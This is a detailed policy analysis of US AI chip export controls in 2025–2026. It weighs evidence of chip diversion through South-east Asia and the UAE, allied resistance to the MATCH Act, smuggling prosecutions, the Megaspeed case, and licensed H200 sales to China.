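Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to four of the five countries. Some pause was to be expected, since shipping without a required licence is illegal and applications take weeks at best. A halt that also covered American-owned data centres would go beyond what the rule requires. It would suggest that Nvidia had concerns beyond getting licences, which would be understandable given the scrutiny it is under.

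### How strong is the evidence of diversion?

The public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. Besides the suspicions about Megaspeed, a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. According to Quartz (2026), the issue behind BIS's May guidance was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment also described smuggling in South-east Asia.

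The case for including Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is harder to assess, because the rule's summary groups all five countries and gives no figures for any of them. BIS may be trying to block the next routes of smugglers, whom the Carnegie Endowment expected to move on to India or Latin America. Restricting Brazil, Latin America's largest economy, fits that prediction, as does restricting Indonesia and Thailand along with their neighbours. But the same reasoning would also cover India, whose buyers need no licence.

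The evidence about the UAE differs in that it consists mainly of the unconfirmed intelligence about G42 and Huawei, officials' worries in the summer of 2025 and the staff warnings against the July rule. It all concerns past ties or future danger, and none of it is a documented case of AI chips leaving an approved Emirati data centre.

This does not show that the UAE is safer. The number of diverted chips that investigators discover depends on how many chips arrive, what share is diverted and how likely investigators are to notice. If 2 per cent of chips are diverted in each of two countries and investigators discover a tenth of those, they will find 200 in a country that imports 100,000 chips and 10 in one that imports 5,000. The first country will look twenty times worse, although a chip is equally likely to be diverted in either.

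Although the numbers are invented, Singapore and Malaysia did have more opportunity to divert chips. Non-Chinese companies there could import chips freely until November 2026, while G42 received its first batch under its own licence only in spring 2026. The UAE's imports also arrived under licences with security conditions, which should have reduced diversion, so a clean record from those years is weak evidence of how approved entities will behave without those licences. A fair comparison would need the number of chips each country received and the number BIS could later locate, and BIS has published neither.

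### Risk or favour?

Supporters of the November rule see it as proof that Washington is serious. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it "sends a message to the CCP", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He added that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China.

He has a point about remote access, since BIS closed much of that gap even though doing so somewhat hurt American chipmakers and friendly governments. Allies also look for this kind of step when they ask whether Washington bears any of the burden itself. His second claim is too strong, because BIS reviews rental applications case by case and had already opened a route for selling H200s to China.

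The opposite reading is that treatment follows political favour. The best evidence for this is the July rule, which includes a promise to MGX and emphasises Emirati investment and help against Iran, although the emirates' trading companies and ports were still as useful to smugglers as before. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy and to revenue for American companies.

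The origin of the November rule also gives this reading some support. BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, after which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule appeared a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. The Information had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

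That makes the timing political, but the scandal also gave officials a reason to worry about diversion. They had been discussing remote access since 2023, so the concern was not new in November. The scandal probably explains why they finally acted then, and perhaps why they were so hard on Singapore and Malaysia. It probably explains the choice of Brazil less well.

Saudi Arabia is the best test of the favour theory. It too pledged investment in the United States, signed a defence agreement and agreed to buy large numbers of American chips. Humain still needs a licence and isn't on a list like G42's, so money and friendship were not enough. Poland and Israel don't fit the theory well either, since neither had to offer anything new to keep the access it had under the 2023 rule.

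The risk theory explains the UAE's treatment poorly. If BIS had applied one standard to every trading hub with Chinese business ties, it could have required licences in both Singapore and the UAE, or exempted trusted local companies in both. Instead, the Emirati government and G42 have exemptions, while BIS's summary describes none for Singapore's government or any Singaporean company.

Risk therefore explains most of the tightening, at least for Singapore and Malaysia, and politics explains most of the UAE's exemption. Chinese companies looking to rent chips must now expect more obstacles almost everywhere, including Abu Dhabi. But South-east Asian governments see themselves treated strictly while the UAE, which faced stricter controls than they did a few months earlier, gets an exemption.

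The obvious request for such a government is a list of approved local companies like the UAE's. BIS's reasons for granting that list included the UAE's help against Iran, its investment and its export controls. Singapore could not easily match the help against Iran, but it could match the investment with its large state funds, and its export controls could be as good or better. If BIS granted the list in return for inspections, customer checks and regular reports, it would show other countries that they can earn access through security. If it granted the list soon after a large investment pledge, critics of the Gulf deals would have a second example of a country gaining access after promising investment.

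## Have allies become less willing to coordinate export controls?

China can buy AI chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. The United States can't prevent the last of these alone, because allied countries supply much of the equipment in a modern chip factory. If the Gulf approvals have made those countries less willing to restrict sales of that equipment to China, they may have hurt the United States more than a few diverted servers would.

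By December 2026, several European governments were openly opposing an American bill on chipmaking equipment. They objected that Washington wanted to force stricter controls on them, not that it had been too lenient with the UAE.

### What the allies control

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features, and it leads the market in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make equipment that coats, etches and cleans the silicon. All these machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so an ally still helps Chinese factories if it lets its engineers work in them.

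The October 2022 US controls covered 11 types of advanced equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Where a foreign substitute exists, an American ban mostly moves the sale to a Dutch or Japanese competitor.

Washington also needs help from companies and customs officers in Asia. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors and has to make sure that new customers aren't fronts for Chinese companies. Customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia can inspect shipments that BIS officers have no authority to open.

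BIS can also impose controls without asking allies to adopt them. It claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology and can threaten foreign companies that ignore its rules. But it still needs a company's government to share records and allow inspections, and that government may refuse if it thinks the US claim violates its sovereignty.

### How sales to Abu Dhabi could affect The Hague

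In 2022 the Biden administration restricted American companies before it had an agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. According to CSIS, it was in a hurry because Chinese companies were stockpiling equipment, and it also wanted to show allies that it would only ask them to bear costs it was willing to bear itself.

That suggests how the Gulf approvals could make allies less willing to coordinate. Allies may resent giving up Chinese sales for a policy that Washington relaxes when Nvidia stands to gain. They may also doubt that the policy will last, which matters because much of the cost is permanent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that limiting the company's sales only pushes Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Washington abandons the controls after three years, ASML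 won't get back the customers those rivals have won.

The argument about whether controls last applies reasonably well to the Gulf, where the limits changed three times in three years. The argument about unequal costs applies poorly, because the Netherlands restricts what ASML sells to China, not to the Gulf, and an Nvidia sale to G42 takes no business from ASML. Such a sale probably creates business for ASML, since TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. A Dutch minister would have grounds to complain about G42 if Chinese companies were gaining access to its chips, but nobody has publicly shown that they are.

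Allies have much more reason to resent Nvidia's sales to China than the Gulf approvals. In January 2026, BIS opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers. Three months later, members of Congress introduced a bill that would stop the Dutch company ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China.

### The fight over the MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act says that the government should "work closely with allies and partners" to align controls on equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also pressure allies to comply. A June version, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, gives officials 90 days to identify the equipment and factories that matter most. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department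 would itself have to apply American controls to their equipment.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to raise objections to a China chip export bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and lawmakers, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The dispute grew much more heated in November, when the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

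On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an obvious interest in a transatlantic quarrel, but it was relaying a Politico report, and European outlets describe the same dispute. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels was already preparing for the bill to pass. The Dutch parliament then warned Congress in a letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

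The protests seem to have had little effect in Washington. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export control bills to the defence bill. The MATCH Act is presumably one of them.

#### What the Europeans object to

This is the best evidence that allied cooperation is weakening, but none of it refers to the Gulf. The officials give sovereignty and national interest as their reasons. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). In a motion, ten Dutch lawmakers also cited harm to the European chip industry.

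Money is plainly part of the reason. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. If that share held in the third quarter, China accounted for about €2.3 billion of the company's record €11.7 billion in sales of products and services. Two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are based in Germany. These governments would have opposed the bill even if the UAE had never received a chip.

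Allies are not refusing to coordinate. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but also that the EU was ready to deepen coordination with the United States on an equal footing. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he also insisted European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That claim is too strong, because Chinese factories can still buy some DUV machines and have older ones serviced, which is why Congress wants the bill.

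The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2018, and in 2023 it agreed to restrict some DUV machines as well, according to Mayer Brown (2023). It made the 2023 decision outside the EU framework, which surprised some of its neighbours. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese steps as significant but often discreet, because both governments want to limit Chinese retaliation. Public statements may therefore make allies look less cooperative than they are. A law that sets a public deadline would remove that discretion, and a Dutch minister who might have quietly agreed to restrict servicing would have to publicly give in to Washington or refuse.

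### Who tightened controls after May 2025?

If the Gulf framework had put governments off, they should have slowed down after it. Several did the opposite:

| Government | Step | Date | Why it may prove less than it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Required permits for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC | June 2025 | Taiwan has its own reasons to fear Chinese chips |
| Malaysia | Required permits to export or tranship American AI chips | July 2025 | Washington was considering restrictions on Malaysia |
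| EU | Promised to adopt US security standards for AI chips | August 2025 | The promise was part of a trade deal |
| EU | Added chipmaking equipment and advanced processors to its common control list | September 2025 | Many members already had national controls |
| Netherlands | Joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains | June 2026 | It went on fighting the MATCH Act |

The European Commission also welcomed the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which had ranked 17 of its members below the rest.

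Taiwan's decision is the strongest evidence that allies are still willing to coordinate. It came a month after Trump's trip to the Gulf and restricted two of the companies that matter most to China's chip industry. Malaysia's permit requirement is nearly as strong evidence, because Malaysian officials had to process applications for chips made elsewhere. In November 2026, however, BIS imposed its own licence requirement on Malaysia, citing the risk of diversion. BIS may have had good reason, but other transit countries could conclude that introducing their own permits won't protect them from American restrictions.

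I left out two other changes because governments had decided on them before the Gulf framework. The Dutch extended their licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan's broader "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for unlisted goods, took effect in October 2025, but the government had approved them in April.

South Korea had a different grievance. In August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their standing permission to bring American equipment into their factories in China. It later let them continue with annual approvals. An ally's biggest companies got less secure terms while Washington was negotiating chip exports to G42. Seoul wanted the standing permissions back, but it doesn't appear to have threatened to loosen its own controls.

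All of these steps came before the UAE got its new status in July 2026. They are good evidence that the 2025 deals did not stop allies from cooperating, but they can't show how allies reacted to the July rule. Officials need months or years to write an export control, so a slowdown that began in July might not be visible yet.

### Tariffs, China and the Gulf

The Gulf deals came during a bad period for American relations with allies, and several other causes would produce the same resentment.

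US tariffs probably worsened relations with allies while making their governments more likely to comply. The EU made its promise on chip security standards under the threat of higher tariffs, so the promise is weak evidence of what the EU would have done without that threat. A government that agrees under pressure may also put less effort into enforcement.

Chip sales to China weaken Washington's case more directly than sales to the Gulf do. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that the United States has approved some high-end Nvidia sales to China even as Pax Silica and the MATCH Act put more pressure on China than ever, and that US partners are not entirely happy about those two measures. A Dutch negotiator can reasonably ask why a Chinese company may buy an H200 while ASML may not repair a machine in Shanghai. American officials can answer that a finished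 chip wears out, while a factory makes millions more. But the complaint is political, and this technical answer is harder to accept when American companies are the ones selling the chips.

The timing is also evidence against the Gulf as a cause of the dispute. Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the MATCH Act in June, before the July rule. The dispute grew in November because the bill was close to becoming law. Reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected spy had increased support for the bill in Congress.

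Commentators have compared US treatment of the Gulf with its treatment of allies. CEPA, for example, said the 2025 deals reversed a policy that had restricted democratic allies such as Estonia and Poland. But no allied official appears to have publicly cited the Gulf approvals as a reason to restrict exports to China less.

Allies' silence about the Gulf approvals doesn't prove that they are indifferent. France has an Emirati promise to finance a large AI campus, so it is unlikely to denounce the UAE's access to chips. Other governments want American chips for themselves and would gain nothing by asking Washington to be stricter with buyers. The approvals may also have added to a general belief that American rules depend on who is asking, which no minister would attribute to a single decision. On the public evidence, though, they were a much smaller cause of the quarrel than the MATCH Act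 or the H200 decision.

### What happened in CoCom

A Cold War precedent gives the critics some support. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1950 and soon included Japan and most of NATO. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from Communist countries. A company could sell something on the embargo list only if its government requested an exception and every member agreed.

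In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued that heavy American use of exceptions in the 1970s weakened US leadership of the group. The numbers are in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress:

| Period | Exceptions approved | For the United States | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 4,423 | 2,178 | 49% |
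| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 49% |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 | 43% |
| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 | 48% |

The United States wanted the strictest embargo, but it was also the biggest user of exceptions to it. It was strict about other members' requests, too. In 1976 CoCom refused 36 requests, none of them American. In 1977 it refused 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of them.

At least part of the explanation for these figures is innocent. Computers accounted for at least half the value of approved exceptions from 1973 on, and American companies were often the preferred or only suppliers. By value, the American share in 1977 was only about a quarter, $55 million out of $214 million, so the United States would have seemed greedier to allies who judged by the number of cases.

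During the Cold War, allies resented how the United States applied export controls. West German officials complained that American policy was inconsistent. They cited President Carter, who refused in July 1978 to let Sperry-Univac, an American company, sell a computer to the Soviet Union, then reversed his decision nine months later. French officials suspected that Washington delayed their exports to help American companies. Malaysian companies could make a similar complaint about the November 2026 rule, which makes them wait for licences that their American competitors don't need.

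But CoCom survived. Its embargo list had 151 items in 1972 and 149 in 1976. Members could override a refusal on grounds of national interest, but they had done so only about 12 times in 30 years. The same study found that European and Japanese officials still considered CoCom useful, even though the American aid that once held it together had ended long before. They had their own reasons for keeping military technology from the Soviet Union.

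Cooperation even recovered in the 1980s. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, an early meeting urged better administration and enforcement, a high-level meeting in 1983 dealt partly with the shortage of staff, space and equipment at CoCom's Paris office, and another in 1985 drew attention to the diversion of goods in transit. The 1983 meeting took place during a bitter quarrel over US attempts to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. That quarrel is a closer parallel to the MATCH Act than the exceptions are, and it suggests that allies can be furious about American overreach and still work with the United States to strengthen controls.

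#### Where the comparison fails

The Gulf approvals let companies sell to a partner that might leak chips to China, whereas CoCom's exceptions let them sell to the Communist countries themselves. The modern equivalent of an American exception is an H200 licence for a buyer in Shenzhen, so Mastanduno's argument is a better criticism of the January 2026 rule than of anything BIS did for G42.

CoCom's members also voted on each other's exceptions, so an American exception in 1976 went through a procedure that the allies shared. The Netherlands had no vote on the US approval of chips for the UAE, and Washington can influence ASML's licences only through persuasion or threats. Allies might resent a unilateral approval more because they had no say in it, or less because it breaks no promise to them.

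China is also a far more important customer than the Soviet Union was. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that the old controls were easier to maintain because the Soviet and Chinese economies then had little trade with the West. Allies now give up much more trade when they cooperate, so doubts about American consistency could weaken cooperation faster than they did in the 1970s.

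### Why join the regimes?

CoCom closed in 1994, and the four current multilateral regimes are looser than it was because each government makes its own licensing decisions. A country that joins has to adopt their lists of controlled goods, employ people to apply them and turn away some business. In return, it gets a say in the lists and, often, easier access to other members' technology. The United States ​gave that easier access mainly through A:5 status.

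The UAE gained more favourable treatment under US export rules without joining any of the four multilateral export control regimes. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) defends the change, arguing that US rules had treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. Squire Patton Boggs sees a shift from reliance on multilateral agreements towards a bilateral relationship.

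The effect on other countries depends on how many of them expect the same treatment. Suppose a government values A:5 status at 50 and puts the burden of joining the regimes at 30. If joining is the only way to get the status, the government gains 20 by joining. If it sees a probability *q* of getting the status without joining, then joining adds only 50 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the burden once *q* is above 0.4. These numbers are invented and leave out the other benefits of membership, but they illustrate how a government can lose interest in joining well before it is confident of an American exemption.

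Part of the harm would fall on other allies. When one member of an export control regime refuses a sale, the others can learn of it, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another country. A trading hub outside the regimes has no duty to tell Japan or Germany about the sales it refuses, even if it works well with BIS.

Regime membership has always been an imperfect test, though. Notes to BIS's country table, reproduced in the Federal Register, exclude Russia from the favourable columns for three regimes it belongs to, and China from the column for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, of which it is a member. Countries can also be kept out, because the regimes admit members by consensus. Russia could block an Emirati application to any of those three, just as China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It would make little sense to penalise the UAE for lacking a membership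 that Russia can veto.

Washington could have asked the UAE to adopt the regimes' lists in its own law and share information about refused sales, which a government can do without being a member. The July rule credits the UAE with a working export control system but doesn't make the country's status depend on following those lists. The rule's main benefits go only to recipients that BIS has named, so a government that wants them for all its companies still has some reason to join the regimes first, as India did.

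## Has enforcement against China become weaker?

Chinese companies can buy smuggled AI chips, rent chips in other countries, or buy chips that BIS has licensed for sale to China. In 2025 and 2026 Washington loosened its rules on licensed sales, did little to restrict foreign rentals until November 2026, and brought its biggest smuggling prosecutions. A licensed sale reflects a change in what BIS allows rather than a failure of enforcement, but it can still make China less certain that it will be denied chips.

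| Route | Recent estimates, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million in 2026, with outer limits of 670,000 and 9 million |
| Licensed sales since December 2025 | about 40,000 delivered by November 2026, out of some 880,000 approved by May |

These figures cover different periods, so they can't be added together. The last row treats an H200 as equal to an H100 because the two have the same total processing performance, although the H200 has more memory.

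### Smuggled chips

The smuggling estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Epoch AI first counted the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for undiscovered smuggling and reached a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. If that is right, more than half of the smuggled chips have never appeared in a court case or a news report.

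Other evidence suggests a large trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100s, within Epoch's range, assuming each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling.

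It is harder to tell whether smuggling grew after the Gulf framework of May 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy. CNAS counted chips on sale at one moment, whereas Epoch estimated all the chips smuggled through 2025, so comparing their figures cannot show whether smuggling grew.

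#### The prosecutions

The largest American case involves servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. One, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder is awaiting trial.

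On 8 December prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen in the same case and alleged that the group had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials had long suspected. The Justice Department also alleges, in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Two of the three people named in the new indictment are fugitives. The indictment appears to be the first time that US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

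Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. In December 2025 they announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas businessman had already pleaded guilty. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Singapore is also prosecuting the head of Aperia, a cloud company that worked with Nvidia. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

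Enforcement activity has increased considerably, which makes it hard to argue that Washington stopped pursuing smugglers after the Gulf deals. But more prosecutions can reflect more smuggling as well as better enforcement. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, about 19 months before the Gulf framework, and charges came 29 months after the scheme began. Today's cases are therefore mostly evidence of how well the controls deterred smuggling in 2023 and 2024.

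#### Megaspeed and Nvidia

A large buyer can worry officials for a long time before they act, as Megaspeed did. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Late in 2025, the US government asked Nvidia to audit the company. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, or 37 per cent.

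Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. It had told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The indictment adds serious allegations, which no court has tested. A complete count by somebody other than the seller would be stronger evidence than any of these statements.

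The government's handling of the case is the best evidence of weak enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly held up an Entity List designation for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action. A supplier may properly ask officials about an investigation into its customer, and the order of events does not prove that the contact caused the pause. A trader who read those reports could still conclude that having a well-connected supplier makes punishment less likely.

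The Justice Department took over the investigation. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Officials needed only a reasonable suspicion of risk to list the companies, so it is hard to see why they waited until after the press had exposed the case.

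Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes the problem for a company that sells through server makers. It is also a reason to check unusually large buyers before the chips ship, when the seller has the most influence.

### Rented chips

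Megaspeed also rented chips in South-east Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was more a gap in policy than a failure of enforcement, because such rentals were generally legal until November 2026 and prosecutors would have had little basis for a case over them alone.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that remote access would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS restricted large rentals in November, so the 2027 figure may be too high.

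*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower and an upper limit, 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide because the largest American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 and don't publish how many they rent to Chinese customers. The upper limit is almost certainly far too high. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents for everything China uses, including smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's own estimate, based on the work Chinese companies do with AI, is 2.8 million, though much of it was guesswork.

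Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is even roughly right, the controls have held China back much less than a reader of the regulations would expect.

### Is there a Gulf case?

No confirmed diversion of AI chips from G42 or Humain appears to be on the public record. The cases described above mostly concern South-east Asia and the United States, and the alleged links between G42 and Huawei involve other technology and predate the approvals. Critics of the Gulf deals have a strong reason to publicise any diversion, but the Democrats' letters and the think-tank papers do not cite one.

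In September 2025, BIS put 32 companies on the Entity List, including two from the UAE, according to PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. Two months later it licensed chips for G42, another Emirati company, so the negotiations did not protect every company in the country. The listings are not evidence about G42's own conduct.

The lack of a confirmed case proves little, mainly because the chips arrived so recently. Humain received its first chips in December 2025, and G42 had received its first by May 2026. If investigators took as long to bring charges as they did in the Super Micro case, they would not charge anyone over G42's first shipment until October 2028.

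A small random inspection could establish much more. If 1 per cent of G42's chips were missing, an inspector who picked 300 at random from its records would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding all 300. Larger losses can be detected with fewer checks. If 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips really were missing, a random sample of ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Neither BIS nor G42 has published a check of this kind.

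The possible harm from the 2025 approvals has an upper limit. The 70,000 GB300s BIS authorised for G42 and Humain equal about 230,000 to 350,000 H100s. If both companies had received all their chips and sent every one to China, the total would still have been about a third to a half of what Epoch thinks smugglers had already delivered. The July 2026 rule does not cap quantity, so this limit does not apply to chips G42 imports under it.

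### Selling directly to China

If US export controls have lost credibility, the strongest alternative to the Gulf approvals as an explanation is that Washington has approved sales to China itself. Those approvals began with the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the 2023 performance limits. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, reversed course in July, and in August agreed to license sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

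The arrangement put a price on an export that officials had restricted for security reasons only four months earlier. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. It raised very little money, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million.

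In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. BIS put it into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to one million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power that China could produce itself that year.

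The January rule was only a partial opening, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, re-exports from other countries, and Chinese companies' data centres abroad. As a result, a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor, although American inspectors would usually find it easier to visit Johor. BIS could at least require American laboratories to test chips exported directly from the United States.

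#### What the House records show

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the act. Nvidia and AMD had applied to send 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026.

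The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers joined that list only after BIS cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so BIS did not ignore the list in every case. The House committee also made the serious charge that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with the sales, though it did not say they were definitely fronts.

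BIS approved 26 per cent of the chips the companies asked for, but it did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been pending or have overlapped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the approved entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and the records end in May. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, less than 5 per cent of the number approved.

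Chinese policy probably explains part of the shortfall. Rhodium Group says the government is trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. The conditions in the January rule may also have slowed deliveries. The approvals have therefore added little to China's computing power so far. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The companies asked for more than three million chips, but BIS approved fewer than one million.

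The credibility of the controls depends on what Washington was willing to approve as well as on what arrived. If nearly all the approved chips were H200s, they came to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 2.5 to 4 times what BIS authorised for G42 and Humain in November 2025. They were also for companies in China, the country the controls are meant to restrain. A Chinese executive trying to judge whether Washington would maintain the controls could therefore learn far more from Tencent's licences than from G42's.

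### Controls suspended for trade talks

Washington has also openly bargained over export controls with Beijing. In May 2025 it required licences for chip-design software, then lifted the requirement in July as part of a trade truce. In September 2025 BIS issued the broader affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, BIS generally had to name each subsidiary to restrict it.

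The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, which many electronics and weapons need. PRIA's list of documents related to the Entity List includes a 2026 Federal Register notice extending a suspension, so the rule was apparently still suspended in December 2026.

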